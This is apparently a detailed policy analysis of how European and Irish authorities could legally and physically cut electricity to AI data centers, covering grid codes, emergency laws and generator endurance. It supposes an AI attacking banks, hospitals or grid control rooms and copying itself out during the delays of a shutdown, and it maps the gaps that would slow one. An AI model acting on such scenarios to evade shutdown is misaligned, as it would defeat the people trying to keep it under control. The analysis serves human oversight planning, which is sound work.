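AI work is also easier to move than cryptocurrency mining. Miners had to pack their machines and find a building with cheap power abroad, whereas a developer that already has enough chips in another country only has to send a checkpoint there. A developer without enough chips abroad can try to ship its own, as the miners did with their machines, unless the government seizes them or blocks their export.

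The political comparison is less clear. Sichuan's leniency did not protect mines once Beijing had turned against them, and local support for AI might disappear as quickly. But Chinese leaders saw mining as a financial risk, whereas they consider AI a national priority, so they would need a much stronger reason to cut off its power.

Officials would also have to decide what to do about the state's own machines. Venezuela reaffirmed its total ban on mining on 7 May 2026, but the country's hashrate still rose by about a fifth that quarter. The state runs most of the country's mines, according to an analyst whom Philpot cites, and officials were enforcing the ban against private miners on the residential grid.

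## Continental Europe: what transmission operators may disconnect, and on whose order

In the European Union, a transmission operator may disconnect a large data center within minutes to protect the electricity system, but for almost no other reason. In China, by contrast, leaders could order grid companies to cut off cryptocurrency mines simply because they wanted mining to stop. A European government that wanted to stop an AI system would need authority from outside electricity law, mostly from national police and emergency powers written for riots and disasters.

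### The plan every operator must have

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017), known as the emergency and restoration code, sets the common rules and applies directly in every member state. In July 2026, ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, still listed the regulation and showed no amendments (ENTSO-E's *Emergency and Restoration*).

Under the code, each transmission operator writes a system defense plan, which sets out how it will keep a disturbance from growing into a blackout. The operator consults distribution operators, large users, the national regulator and neighboring grids, and reviews the plan at least every five years. The plan includes a list of "high priority significant grid users", who get special terms for disconnection and reconnection. The regulator approves this list or the principles behind it, unless national law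 already defines who belongs on it. The code does not specify which types of customer qualify, so a data center could have priority in one member state but not in another.

"Significant grid user" is the code's term for the power plants and large customers it covers. These include every site that takes its power directly from the transmission grid, such as a 100-megawatt data center with its own transmission connection. A data center on a distribution operator's lines normally doesn't qualify unless it provides services for the defense plan.

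### Blocks of load and named sites

The code provides three ways to disconnect customers, and only one of them can single out a data center.

| Procedure | Trigger | Speed | What goes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic disconnection | Frequency falls to a set level | Under a second | Blocks of load on lines fitted with relays |
| Manual demand disconnection | Overload, low voltage, or a shortage that other help can't cover | Probably minutes | An amount of load in megawatts |
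| Disconnection of a significant grid user | Frequency or power flows outside safe limits | Probably minutes | One named site |

The European grid runs at 50 hertz, and frequency falls when demand exceeds supply. In continental Europe, relays must disconnect 5 percent of a country's load at 49 hertz. If frequency keeps falling, the total must reach 45 percent by 48 hertz, in at least six steps. The relays act without a human decision at the time, and operators may not add any deliberate delay. On 4 November 2006, when the continental grid broke into three parts, such relays cut off about 17 gigawatts in western Europe within seconds. In the Iberian blackout of 2025, relays acted but couldn't prevent the collapse.

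Automatic disconnection would be a very poor way to cut power to one particular data center. Suppose a country has a load of 60 gigawatts, and a 100-megawatt site is as likely as any other customer to be on a line with a relay. The first step disconnects 3 gigawatts, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of including the site. Even if the relays disconnected 45 percent of the country's load, the site would have a 55 percent chance of keeping its grid supply.

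Manual disconnection isn't much more precise. The transmission operator tells each distribution operator how many megawatts to drop, and the distribution operator must do so "without undue delay". In a long shortage, the cuts usually rotate among districts. Switzerland is outside the EU but on the same grid, and its office for economic supply (BWL) has published draft rules for rotating cuts in *Abschaltungen im Elektrizitätsnetz zur Sicherstellung der Versorgung mit elektrischer Energie* (2025). Each area would lose power for up to four hours at a time, with exemptions for vital users, and a data center's diesel would easily last that long.

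Only the third procedure resembles a deliberate cut. Under Articles 18 and 20, the transmission operator may disconnect a significant grid user, directly or through a distribution operator. The user must then stay disconnected until the operator gives further instructions. The operator can also set a level of consumption that a user listed in the plan must hold, provided the user's equipment can do so. It could therefore order a listed data center to drop to a tenth of its normal demand while staying connected.

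Transmission operators already disconnect some industrial customers under contract. On 8 January 2021, after the continental grid split in two, they cut off about 1.7 gigawatts of industrial load in France and Italy under contracts in which the owners had agreed to sudden interruptions. Operators could disconnect a data center with such a contract just as easily, although its owner would presumably make sure that backup generators could take over.

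An AI system attacking the grid might try to disable the control room before anyone could order a cut. The code requires every transmission operator to have a second control room at another location, with backup power for at least 24 hours. Staff must be able to move operations there within three hours. An attack on the main room might therefore delay a cut by three hours, if the backup room's systems were still sound.

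### Why a dangerous AI is no ground for disconnection

An operator may start the manual procedures only if the grid is already in an emergency that ordinary measures can't fix, or if the operator's security analysis shows that the grid needs them. A data center that draws steady power while its AI hacks into banks meets neither condition. Operators must also activate only the measures that are necessary, and treat users proportionately and without discrimination.

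A government could press an operator to declare a false emergency, but it couldn't keep up the pretense for long. Within 30 days of disconnecting a site, the operator must send the regulator a detailed explanation of its reasons and the effects. The owner can also complain to the regulator, which normally has two months to decide. Both checks come too late to stop a cut, so their main effect is to give the operator's managers a reason to refuse one that lacks a better legal basis.

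The code might still apply to an AI data center in two cases. In the first, an AI attacks the electricity system. The grid could then be in a real emergency, and the operator could argue that the attack would continue until the data center stopped. Nobody has tested this reading, and the articles on disconnection are about correcting frequency and power flows. One site's demand may make little difference to either.

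The other case is a site whose training runs cause swings in demand like those Malik's interviewees described. If the swings endangered the grid, the operator could disconnect the site for exactly the reason the code is meant to cover. The owner could get the power back by fixing the swings, and then continue the same training run.

### What the AI Act can restrict

The EU's AI Act of 2024 doesn't give anyone power over a data center's electricity. Under Article 93, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict its availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it, but this request doesn't bind the grid company. The Commission has been able to enforce these requests since August 2026, and a provider that refuses risks a fine.

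The market in question is the EU's, so a provider could comply by blocking European customers while the same machines in Frankfurt kept serving customers in Asia. A model still in training may not be on the market at all. The Act also leaves national security to the member states.

The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, comes closer because it covers companies that sell data center services. National authorities can give such a company binding instructions to prevent or end a security incident. If an AI was attacking other organizations from one of the company's buildings, those instructions might well include switching off the machines. They would also go to the people who control the generators, unlike an order to the grid company. If those people refused, the authority would need some other law to cut the power.

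So the legal basis for a cut has to come from national law, which is quite different in Germany, France and the Netherlands.

### Germany

Four transmission operators each cover part of Germany: 50Hertz, Amprion, TenneT Germany and TransnetBW. Their ordinary emergency powers come from section 13 of the Energy Industry Act. When an operator's grid is under threat, it must first use its own switches, its contracts with users and its reserves. If that isn't enough, it may order changes to any generation or consumption in its area. The threat must be technical, such as a local failure, an overloaded line or unstable voltage.

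Section 13 also protects the operator from claims for financial losses if the conditions for acting were met. An operator that disconnected a data center for any other reason would lose this protection, so its lawyers would want a written order from a public authority first.

The Energy Security Act (EnSiG) gives the federal government much wider powers, which the German parliament's research service describes in *Handlungsspielräume von Bund und Ländern bei Energieversorgungskrisen* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026). If the energy supply is disrupted or in immediate danger, the government can issue ordinances covering everything from energy production to energy use. The upper house of parliament doesn't need to agree to an ordinance that lasts six months or less. Once the supply is actually disrupted, the government can delegate its power over electricity and gas to the federal network agency,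 the Bundesnetzagentur, which also carries out the measures.

The government can issue ordinances under the law quickly. Parliament passed the first version in November 1973, during the oil crisis, and the government used it that same month to ban driving on Sundays.

The Bundesnetzagentur has thought most about using these powers for gas, after Russia cut its deliveries in 2022. In a severe shortage, the agency would become the "federal load distributor", whose task is to cover vital needs (Bundesnetzagentur's *Handlungsoptionen und Entscheidungen des Bundeslastverteilers*). It would directly order individual consumers, usually large ones, to shut off, according to *FAQ Gasmangellage*, a customer guide from the municipal utility Stadtwerke Bad Nauheim. An electricity order on the same model could name a single data center, but it would rely on the recipient to switch off, as with the dye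 works in Zhejiang.

An older ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft's *Verordnung über die Sicherstellung der Elektrizitätsversorgung*, does cover electricity. It makes the economy ministry the federal load distributor, with the economy ministries of the 16 states below it. These ministries can issue orders about the supply, purchase and use of electricity, including to consumers. The ordinance seems to be one of the laws meant for war and acute international tension, which would make it unavailable in most AI emergencies.

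The EnSiG could be used against an AI only if the AI was attacking the energy supply. The cause of a supply crisis doesn't matter, according to the Bundestag's researchers, so one caused by an AI shutting down power plants could count. But the disruption would have to be so serious that households and businesses could no longer meet their basic energy needs. Any ordinance issued under the law would also have to serve to secure those needs, and there would have to be no milder way to do so. The law would not cover an AI that attacked only hospitals or banks, however much damage it did.

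For such an AI, the best legal basis is probably ordinary police law. Each German state lets its police and public order authorities take the steps needed to avert a danger to public safety, and computer crime committed from a building in that state would almost certainly count as one. The authorities would first order the data center's operator to shut down. If the operator refused or couldn't be reached, they could send officers in, or order the grid company to help even though it had done nothing wrong. The grid company could claim compensation from the state.

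Police law applies to generators as well as grid power, so a single decision could cover both. But in Germany this authority belongs to the states, and the federal government can't normally give orders to their police. For a data center in Frankfurt, federal ministers would have to persuade the government of Hesse to act.

### France

France has a single transmission operator, RTE. Its dispatchers decide when the grid needs load shedding, and distribution operators carry out most of it. The largest, Enedis, runs about 95 percent of the distribution network.

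A French ministerial order of 5 July 1990 protects certain users from disconnection: hospitals, safety lighting and signals, and industrial sites where an interruption would be dangerous, particularly those important to national defense. Prefects, who represent the central government in each department, draw up the local lists of protected sites. The order has no category for data centers, so an owner would have to persuade the prefect that the site fits one of the existing ones.

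The French government prepared to use this system in the winter of 2022–23, when many nuclear reactors were out of service. It planned local cuts of no more than two hours. People could have looked these up the evening before, so the operator of an AI data center would have had a night's warning. The winter was mild and the cuts never happened.

France's Energy Code also lets the government control how energy is distributed in a shortage. The energy minister can take temporary safeguard measures in a serious crisis on the energy market, or when the grid or people's safety is at risk. The minister might invoke people's safety to stop a dangerous AI, but the provision was evidently written with power plants and their licenses in mind, and a court might not accept that it covers a customer whose electricity supply is working normally.

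The law on local government gives prefects a more promising power. In urgent cases, when public order or safety requires it and their ordinary means aren't enough, they may requisition any goods or services and the people needed to run them. A prefect could in principle requisition the dispatchers of RTE or Enedis to open the switches that feed a data center, and requisition the site itself to keep its generators off. Prefects answer to the central government, so the French government wouldn't have to persuade a regional politician, as the German government would.

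Prefects have used this power against energy companies' workers. During a strike in October 2010, a prefect requisitioned most of the staff of the Grandpuits refinery, east of Paris. A court suspended the order because it was too broad, and the prefect soon issued a narrower one. An order to cut power to one data center would be narrow from the start, but it would also be the first of its kind, so a judge would have less precedent to rely on.

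Anyone who claims a serious and plainly illegal violation of a basic freedom can ask a French administrative judge for an urgent ruling, which is due within 48 hours. A data center with a large stock of diesel can run on its generators for about that long. If the prefect cut only the grid supply, the owner could get it restored before any chips stopped. To prevent that, the prefect's order would have to cover the generators as well.

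### The Netherlands

A transmission operator can greatly restrict new users without having much power over existing ones, as in the Netherlands. TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, and the regional distribution operators have run out of capacity in large parts of the country, and more than 10,000 businesses and other large users are waiting for a new or bigger connection. A company that wanted to build an AI data center there might wait years. This shortage is one of Europe's tightest limits on future AI compute, although nobody intended it as one.

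A data center that already has a connection is in a much stronger position, because the operator owes it the capacity in its contract. In congested areas, grid companies pay large users to consume less at busy hours, and some of the largest must offer to do so. Newer rules also let the companies take back contracted capacity that a customer has left unused for a long time. An AI data center running at full load has no unused capacity to lose, and it could cover a few busy hours a day from batteries or generators.

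In an acute emergency, TenneT can disconnect a large user under the EU code, like any other transmission operator. For a cut aimed at an AI, the most useful Dutch law may be Article 175 of the Municipalities Act. When there is a disaster or serious disorder, or good reason to fear one, it lets the mayor give any order he or she considers necessary to limit the danger. The order may depart from other laws, but not from the constitution. If the emergency extends beyond one municipality, the mayor who chairs the safety region takes over this power.

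This may be the fastest way to get an order in the three countries, because a mayor can issue one alone, without waiting for an ordinance. But mayors usually use emergency orders for football riots and unexploded bombs, and few would feel able to judge whether an AI had escaped its owner's control. A mayor would probably act only after a call from The Hague, and would have to accept that an attack on computers in other countries legally counted as a disaster.

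| | Germany | France | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationing in a shortage | Federal government or Bundesnetzagentur | Energy minister; prefects list priority users | TenneT and distribution operators, under a disconnection plan |
| Most likely ground for stopping an AI | Danger to public safety | Urgent threat to public order or safety | Disaster or serious disorder |
| Who would give that order | State police or public order authority | Prefect | Mayor or chair of the safety region |

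The last two rows are inferences from laws that don't mention AI. No authority in the three countries has used those laws to cut a data center's power.

### Whether it matters who owns the grid

Comparing the three countries is a reasonable way to test whether state ownership makes it easier to cut power, because their transmission operators work under the same EU rules but have very different owners.

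| Operator | Owners | Where its grid usually begins |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | State-owned EDF and other public institutions | 63 kilovolts |
| TenneT (Netherlands) | Dutch state | 110 kilovolts |
| TransnetBW | Mainly EnBW, a largely public energy company, with a minority for the German state bank KfW | 220 kilovolts |
| 50Hertz | Belgium's listed Elia Group, 80 percent; KfW, 20 percent | 220 kilovolts |
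| Amprion | Mostly insurers and pension funds | 220 kilovolts |

The legal rules on disconnection are the same whoever owns the transmission operator. RTE and Amprion may disconnect a customer on the same grounds, and both must explain the disconnection to a regulator afterwards. EU law also requires transmission operators to run their grids independently of companies that produce or sell electricity, so a government that owns both kinds of company must keep them separate. A minister who asked TenneT, as its shareholder, to switch off a data center would be asking its managers to break the law, as would a minister who asked Amprion.

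Ownership could matter more for how willingly managers act on a doubtful order. Managers of a state company may trust the government to cover any damages and may fear losing their jobs if they refuse. Private owners would want a written guarantee, which might take a few hours to arrange. That is a small part of the time needed to stop a site that has a day's diesel.

A government can also take control of a private energy company. Under the EnSiG, the German economy ministry can place a company that runs critical energy facilities under trusteeship, replace its managers and give them instructions. It did this in 2022 with Gazprom Germania and the German subsidiaries of the Russian oil company Rosneft. But the ministry can do this only if there is a concrete danger that the company will fail in its duty to supply energy, and a grid company that refuses to cut off a paying customer is fulfilling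 that duty.

The Dutch state owns all of TenneT's Dutch grid but does not control managers and courts as the Chinese Communist Party does. China's advantage therefore comes more from that control than from ownership.

The last column of the table probably matters more than the owners do. German distribution operators run most of the country's 110-kilovolt lines, which can supply a 100-megawatt site. In France and the Netherlands, a site of that size would usually be the transmission operator's customer. A French or Dutch authority would therefore have one obvious company to call, while a German one would first have to find out which of more than 800 distribution operators supplied the building. The EU code's power to disconnect a named site might also not apply to that building.

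### A cut in several countries at once

No one can order a cut across the whole EU. National security is the sole responsibility of each member state under the EU treaty, and the European Commission has no authority over dispatch centers. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, can't instruct its members. If an AI were running in six member states, each government would have to decide under its own law that it was dangerous.

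Coordinating the disconnections would be easier physically. The continental grid keeps enough reserves to absorb a sudden change of 3 gigawatts. If the EU has less than 5 percent of the world's AI compute, as MUFG estimates, and European chips use as much power as others, the EU's AI data centers drew less than 5 percent of the world total of 13.8 gigawatts in 2024, or less than about 0.7 gigawatts. The grid could have absorbed the loss of all of them in the same minute. The margin is shrinking, since a single campus planned near Paris would draw 1.4 gigawatts, and dispatchers would soon have to agree on an order in which to disconnect sites.

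If a government isolated an uncooperative neighbor by opening the power lines between them, data centers there would keep running unless the neighbor was so short of power that it had to shed load. Under the code, an operator also has to coordinate such a step with its neighbors except in a technical emergency.

Differences in how quickly governments can find a legal basis would do the most harm. Suppose three countries each have 200 megawatts of the targeted load, and every site has enough diesel for 24 hours. Two governments find a legal basis and disconnect their sites within four hours, but the third takes three days. After 28 hours, 67 percent of the load is shut down, and the rest keeps running until the end of the fourth day. An AI that can copy itself over the internet has almost three more days to use the machines in the third country, or to copy itself from them to machines outside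 Europe. The three governments would do better to agree to cut power at the same hour, if they could keep the plan secret until then.

EU law could also slow a government down. Cutting off a data center that serves customers across the single market restricts trade between member states, so the government would have to justify it on grounds such as public security. Article 347 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU permits wider departures from the treaties during a serious internal disturbance, but lawyers read it narrowly. According to the German Bundestag's researchers, single terrorist acts and one-off supply crises aren't enough. The situation has to threaten the existence of the state, as would a civil war or an accident at a large technical installation that endangered the whole system. Of the examples in the literature they cite, the accident might fit a runaway AI best. The government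 would have to prove that its case was that serious, and the Court of Justice could review its claim.

Member states must also consider one another's interests in energy policy, and the Court of Justice enforces this duty. Because the duty concerns the security of energy supply, it would matter only if a cut left a neighbor's grid short of power or unstable.

Having to pay compensation would not deter a government that truly feared the AI from ordering a short power cut. In Germany, an operator whose own site causes the danger generally gets nothing, though innocent tenants in the same building might have a claim. If the government had to pay for all the lost computing time at a 100-megawatt site with about 67,000 GPUs, each renting for $2 an hour, it would owe about $3.2 million a day, or $22 million for a week. A wrongful cut that lasted for months, or that ruined a company's only training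 cluster, would cost much more, and officials who weren't yet sure of the danger would have to weigh that before giving the order.

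## Ireland: limits on new connections and powers over existing sites

Ireland is in the EU, so its transmission operator, EirGrid, may disconnect a named site under the same emergency code as operators on the continent. But data centers use a far larger share of the electricity in Ireland than in Germany or France, and the Irish authorities regulate them much more closely. The authorities can refuse to connect a new site, cap what an existing one takes from the grid, and order it to cut back in a shortage. None of these measures would stop a data center with working generators, and a December 2025 policy requires nearly every new data center to have a power plant as well.

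### Nearly a quarter of Irish electricity

Data centers used 7,663 gigawatt-hours in 2025, or 23 percent of Ireland's metered electricity, up from 5 percent in 2015, according to the CSO, Ireland's statistics office. The 2025 figure is equivalent to an average demand of about 875 megawatts. Sargent (2026) found in official documents that the daily peak reached 1,000 megawatts in June 2026 (*Data centre power demand hits 1,000MW blackout risk safety threshold*). The energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), cites an EirGrid forecast that contracts already signed will raise data centers' share to 31 percent by 2034.

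According to the law firm Matheson's guide, *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision*, 97 percent of Ireland's data centers are in Dublin. If the control room couldn't open a switch remotely, a crew could probably drive to almost any of them within about an hour.

The state owns EirGrid, which runs the transmission grid and its dispatch center. ESB Networks, part of a largely state-owned power company, runs the distribution grid. Customers that want 20 megavolt-amperes (MVA) or more apply to EirGrid for a connection, and smaller customers apply to ESB Networks, according to EirGrid's *Demand connections*. For a data center, one MVA is roughly one megawatt. ESB Networks told the regulator in its *Review of Large Energy Users Connection Policy* that it had connected more than 440 megawatts of data centers to its own lines. To cut those off, EirGrid's dispatchers would have to pass the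 order to ESB Networks.

A minister can't simply tell the regulator, the CRU, what to do. An official answer in the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2024) describes the CRU as independent and accountable to a parliamentary committee, not to the minister.

Ireland's Central Statistics Office has no ready-made list of data centers. It finds them by searching for the names of known operators, reading industry reports and examining customers that use a lot of electricity. EirGrid is better informed, since it sent data centers new instructions on reducing their demand in June 2026. An official who needed a list of data centers and a contact at each large site would do best to start with EirGrid.

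### The direction of November 2021

By 2021, EirGrid was warning that the grid around Dublin was running out of capacity and the country might run short of power. On 23 November that year, the CRU responded with a direction, CRU/21/124, on how the two grid companies should judge applications from data centers. Capacity Media's *Regulator puts the brakes on Ireland’s 23bn data centre market* lists the criteria they had to consider: whether the site was in a "constrained" area (one where the grid was already short of capacity), whether the applicant would bring its own generation, how flexible its demand was, and whether it could reduce consumption on request.

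The CRU considered a pause on new data centers but decided against it, calling the criteria in its direction "the most equitable solution", according to Silicon Republic's *New directions for grid operators on data centre applications*. Under the direction, the grid companies could make an offer only if it was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. Lawyers at William Fry call the result a de facto moratorium, although the regulator's position was that a moratorium would be inappropriate and contrary to government policy. The lawyers' description fits what happened better, because a company could apply but had little chance of an offer around Dublin.

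Estimates of how many projects the direction stopped come from the industry. In a submission to the regulator, the trade body Digital Infrastructure Ireland wrote that grid applications had been frozen since early 2020 and that the grid companies then rejected them under the direction. It also said gas connections for on-site generation had been on hold since 2022. The consultancy DC Byte found that only one larger project went ahead of the many that companies had planned, according to *Irsko se po čtyřleté pauze znovu otevírá pro výstavbu datových center* in the Czech trade magazine Computertrends. The trade body has an interest in making the damage sound severe, and some of the planned projects would have failed anyway.

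Meanwhile, data centers that already had connections used more electricity during what lawyers called a moratorium. Their consumption rose 91 percent, from 4,012 gigawatt-hours in 2021 to 7,663 in 2025. Companies typically contract for more capacity than they need at first and fill the building over several years, and the direction didn't take back the capacity they hadn't yet used.

A government that refused new connections to limit AI compute might likewise see no effect on the country's total for years, and companies could still replace older servers with AI chips without asking the grid company for anything.

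### The power plant requirement of December 2025

On 12 December 2025 the CRU replaced the direction with a new policy, CRU/2025236. It applies only to data centers, and what they must provide depends on their maximum import capacity, the most power they may draw from the grid.

| Maximum import capacity | Generation the data center must provide | Whether the plant could supply the site during a grid cut |
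|---|---|---|
| Under 1 MVA | None | – |
| 1 MVA to under 10 MVA | A plant on the site's own side of the meter, covering all of its demand | Probably |
| 10 MVA or more | A plant or storage on site or nearby, with its own grid connection and meter | Only with a direct link to the site |

The generation at a large site must be dispatchable, meaning it can run on demand, as gas turbines and batteries can but wind farms can't. Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025), another law firm's guide, explains that a "nearby" plant must be electrically rather than geographically close, preferably at the same connection point. Several data centers may share a plant, and it must sell its output in the wholesale market.

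The regulator also discounts each plant's nominal capacity to allow for breakdowns and maintenance, an adjustment it calls de-rating. If a gas plant counts for 90 percent of its capacity, a 100-megawatt data center needs about 111 megawatts of gas generation. The data center can't draw its full load from the grid until the plant is ready.

Every data center of 1 MVA or more must also, within six years of being switched on, match 80 percent of its yearly consumption with new renewable electricity generated in the country. A 100-megawatt site running at full load uses 876 gigawatt-hours a year, so it would need about 700 gigawatt-hours of renewable electricity. That takes roughly 285 megawatts of onshore wind turbines if they produce 28 percent of their theoretical maximum. The wind farm can be anywhere in the Republic, so it would not power a data center that had lost its grid connection.

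Applicants still face problems in areas where the grid is constrained. The decision refers to "significant pressures" on the grid in the greater Dublin region, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025). But the grid companies must now consider the particular connection point, not just the region. They must also publish where capacity is available, so developers can check before buying land.

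If a data center's plant performs badly or its owner misses the renewable target, the grid companies can lower its import capacity or make the connection "non-firm", meaning they may reduce supply when the grid is under strain. Matheson expects such penalties to be temporary. The policy changes nothing for an existing site unless its owner asks for more capacity. The grid companies still judge applications made before 12 December 2025 by the 2021 criteria.

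### Applying the policy in 2026

The government followed in January with the Large Energy User Action Plan, which aims to attract data centers. It favors "green energy parks", where large energy users would build near wind and solar farms, mostly after 2030. In May, EirGrid's *Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy Version 3* (2026) turned the regulator's decision into an application procedure.

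It is too early to see much effect from the new rules, because a developer has to finance and build a power plant along with the data center. DC Byte expects the first very large projects under the rules to open after 2027. The grid companies' early soundings suggest that data centers could add 5.8 gigawatts of demand in the medium term, almost six times their peak in June 2026. Companies often approach several countries about the same project, so the final figure may be much lower.

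The policy may not survive in its present form. Three environmental groups are challenging it in the High Court, arguing that it lets data centers rely on fossil fuels. The hearing began in November 2026 (The Irish Times, *High Court begins hearing challenge to data centre energy policy*, 2026). The CRU's lawyers replied that its main role is to protect security of supply (The Irish Times, *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework*, 2026). A ruling against the CRU could delay new sites for years, but it wouldn't cut off any that are already connected.

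### New limits on existing sites

EirGrid gained more control over existing data centers in 2026 because it feared that too many of them would leave the grid at once. Like the sites in northern Virginia, Irish data centers switch to backup power when the voltage dips. After a fault at a Dublin substation on 6 June, they cut their draw from the grid by about 480 megawatts, or 52 percent, according to elDiarioAR's *Irlanda toma medidas ante el “significativo riesgo” de apagones*.

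The island of Ireland has a small grid, which EirGrid runs jointly with the operator in Northern Ireland. The two companies estimate that the grid can lose at most 900 megawatts of demand at once and remain stable. EirGrid calculated that in some scenarios a fault could lead data centers to drop 90 percent of their demand. At their June peak of 1,000 megawatts, that would be 900 megawatts, equal to the estimated limit.

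On 22 September the CRU approved a change to the grid code, the technical rulebook for everyone connected to the grid. The change, which took effect five weeks later, requires every site on the transmission grid, old or new, to stay connected through short faults. Each site must return to at least 90 percent of its previous demand within half a second of the voltage recovering.

Few data centers can do this yet. The rest must ask for a 24-month exemption, which comes with a monthly limit on the part of their demand that doesn't meet the new rules. EirGrid proposed to base the limit on the site's busiest month in 2025, according to Arthur Cox's *Energy Update* (2026). Suppose a site with a 100-megawatt contract averaged 60 megawatts in that month. If none of its equipment complied, it could draw an average of about 60 megawatts from the grid, with peaks of up to 66.

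According to Mondaq's *Energy Update*, a legal briefing, a site that exceeds its limit breaches the grid code, and a site that neither complies nor has an exemption also breaches its connection agreement. Lawyers at the firm Arthur Cox call it unusual to restrict what customers may do under existing contracts in this way.

The limit partly closes the gap in the 2021 direction, because a company can no longer fill up an old connection with AI chips unless its power equipment meets the new standard. But the limit applies only to grid electricity, so a company with a suitable power plant of its own could still install the chips.

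EirGrid also has a procedure for ordering data centers to reduce demand whenever a fault could cause too much of that demand to drop off the grid. It was due to begin using the procedure in July 2026. The most valuable part for an official planning a shutdown may be the working communication channel between the dispatch center and each large site.

The 900-megawatt limit would also slow a deliberate cut. At the June peak, a dispatcher who opened every data center's switches at once would remove 1,000 megawatts, more than a quarter of the Republic's average load, and might black out the island. Disconnecting the sites in four groups of 250 megawatts, ten minutes apart, would take half an hour and give power plants time to reduce their output. That delay is short compared with the day a site could run on its stored diesel, and would matter only if an AI could use the half hour to copy itself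 from the last group to somewhere else.

### Cutting back in a shortage

When Ireland runs short of electricity, EirGrid declares a red alert and ESB Networks then follows its load-shedding plan. Under "mandatory demand curtailment", ESB Networks can instruct customers connected at 110 kilovolts or more to draw less from the grid, before it asks other customers to save electricity. Large data centers are the obvious candidates. If these reductions aren't enough, ESB Networks can cut off areas in turn.

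Some older data centers have accepted stricter terms. Under EirGrid's connection policies of 2019 and 2020, companies around Dublin could get "flexible" capacity, which they have to give up when the dispatch center tells them to. A dispatcher can make a specific site give up this capacity without declaring a national emergency, but only for the sake of the grid.

A data center would normally comply with a red alert by starting its diesel generators, as some Chinese data centers did during the 2021 power shortage. A red alert can therefore stop every large data center in Ireland from drawing grid power while all their chips keep running.

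Data centers that meet the 2025 generation requirement will be exempt from mandatory curtailment. The exemption makes sense in a shortage because their plants supply the market. But as a result, mandatory curtailment, the grid companies' quickest way to reduce a data center's demand, will apply mostly to older sites.

### Legal grounds for switching off an AI

Neither the curtailment rules nor the connection policy provides grounds for acting against an AI that is harming people while its data center draws power normally. EirGrid could probably disconnect a site that persistently broke its connection agreement, as grid companies normally can, but a government that needed to act quickly would have to use other powers.

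The Electricity Regulation Act 1999, which set up the regulator (the CRU), seems to contain a power like the French energy minister's. In a sudden energy crisis, or if people's safety or the grid is under threat, the minister may direct the CRU to take protective measures. An AI that attacked power stations would be a good case for using this power. An AI that attacked hospitals would also threaten people's safety, but a judge might doubt that an electricity law was meant for that. The order would have to go from the minister through the CRU to a grid company before anyone cut the power.

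The Fuels (Control of Supplies) Acts of 1971 and 1982 are better suited to stopping the generators. If the government decides that the common good requires control over fuel supplies, the minister can regulate who gets fuel. In principle, the minister could forbid diesel deliveries to one data center. The owner could object that the acts are for sharing out scarce fuel and that there was plenty. That objection would be stronger against using the acts to cut a site off from the grid, even if electricity counts as a fuel.

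Ordinary courts may be quicker than either. The attorney general can ask a High Court judge for an urgent injunction, at night if necessary and without the other side present, and anyone who disobeys it risks prison for contempt. Under a 2017 law on computer crime, police can also ask a District Court judge for a warrant to enter a building and seize computers used for hacking. Both routes deal with the computers themselves, so they apply whether the power comes from the grid, a diesel generator or a gas turbine.

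These laws assume that a person did something wrong. If an AI hacked hospitals on its own, without its developer's intent or knowledge, lawyers could argue for some time over whether there had been a crime. An injunction is easier to justify, because the judge would mainly have to believe that serious harm was likely and that damages wouldn't make up for it.

Parliament could also create the missing legal power overnight. On the night of 6 February 2013, both houses passed a law to liquidate a failed bank, the Irish Bank Resolution Corporation, and the president signed it early the next morning. But the government had been preparing that bill for some time. It has no known draft for an AI emergency, and ministers would first have to persuade a majority that the danger was real.

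The owner could challenge such a law as an attack on property rights. The Irish constitution shields emergency laws from challenge only in time of war or armed rebellion. A court case wouldn't necessarily restore electricity, but a judge could suspend a shutdown that looked arbitrary.

The table compares what these measures would do to a data center that has enough generators for its full load.

| Measure | Who gives the order | Effect on the computers |
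|---|---|---|
| Mandatory curtailment in a shortage | EirGrid or ESB Networks | Run on generators |
| Curtailment because of fault risk | EirGrid | Slow down or run on generators |
| Monthly limit on grid demand | EirGrid, as a condition of an exemption | Growth stops unless the site supplies itself |
| Disconnection from the grid | EirGrid or ESB Networks | Run on generators |
| Ban on fuel deliveries, after disconnection | Energy minister | Stop when the tanks are empty |
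| Injunction | High Court | Stop if the operator obeys |
| Police search and seizure | District Court | Stop once officers have the machines switched off |

A grid cut would be more effective in Ireland if it covered every data center. At the average load of 875 megawatts, their backup generators would together burn about 5.5 million liters of diesel a day, or some 156 tanker loads. Irish road vehicles use roughly 10 million liters a day, so suppliers would suddenly have to increase deliveries by more than half, with nearly all the extra fuel going to the Dublin area. Most sites would probably run out within days even without a ban on deliveries. The owner of a single disconnected site would have a much better chance of getting enough fuel.

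### Sites that can outlast a cut

The 2025 policy protects the grid by requiring a power plant for each new data center, but this could also make those data centers harder to shut down. According to Mondaq's legal guide *Ireland’s Data Centre Connections*, every data center must be able to run entirely on its own generation if needed. The plant must also be available year-round, except during maintenance, so a standby generator with a permit for a few hundred hours wouldn't qualify.

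For the largest sites, the problem is smaller than this suggests. Their plants need a separate grid connection, and in the simplest arrangement the plant's electricity reaches the data center through the grid. If the dispatcher opens the data center's switches, the plant can't supply it. EirGrid can also order the plant to stop, because the plant takes part in the wholesale market and must follow dispatch instructions.

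This arrangement could make a large cut safer. When a 100-megawatt data center and a plant producing 100 megawatts disconnect together, supply and demand fall by the same amount, and the grid frequency hardly changes. A dispatcher could then disconnect more sites at once without reaching the 900-megawatt limit.

But an owner who has paid for a power plant will want to use it during an outage. A cable could physically connect a plant to a data center next door, and Mondaq's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that parliament is considering a bill to allow and regulate "direct lines" between generators and customers. A data center with such a line, and with equipment that keeps the plant stable without the grid, could run for as long as it had gas.

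Sites between 1 and 10 MVA already have to put their power plants on their own side of the meter. These sites are too small for frontier training, but 10 megawatts can power more than 6,000 GPUs, and a few thousand GPUs could serve a trained model to a great many users. Ireland may therefore end up with small AI sites that are harder to shut down by cutting grid power than the big campuses are.

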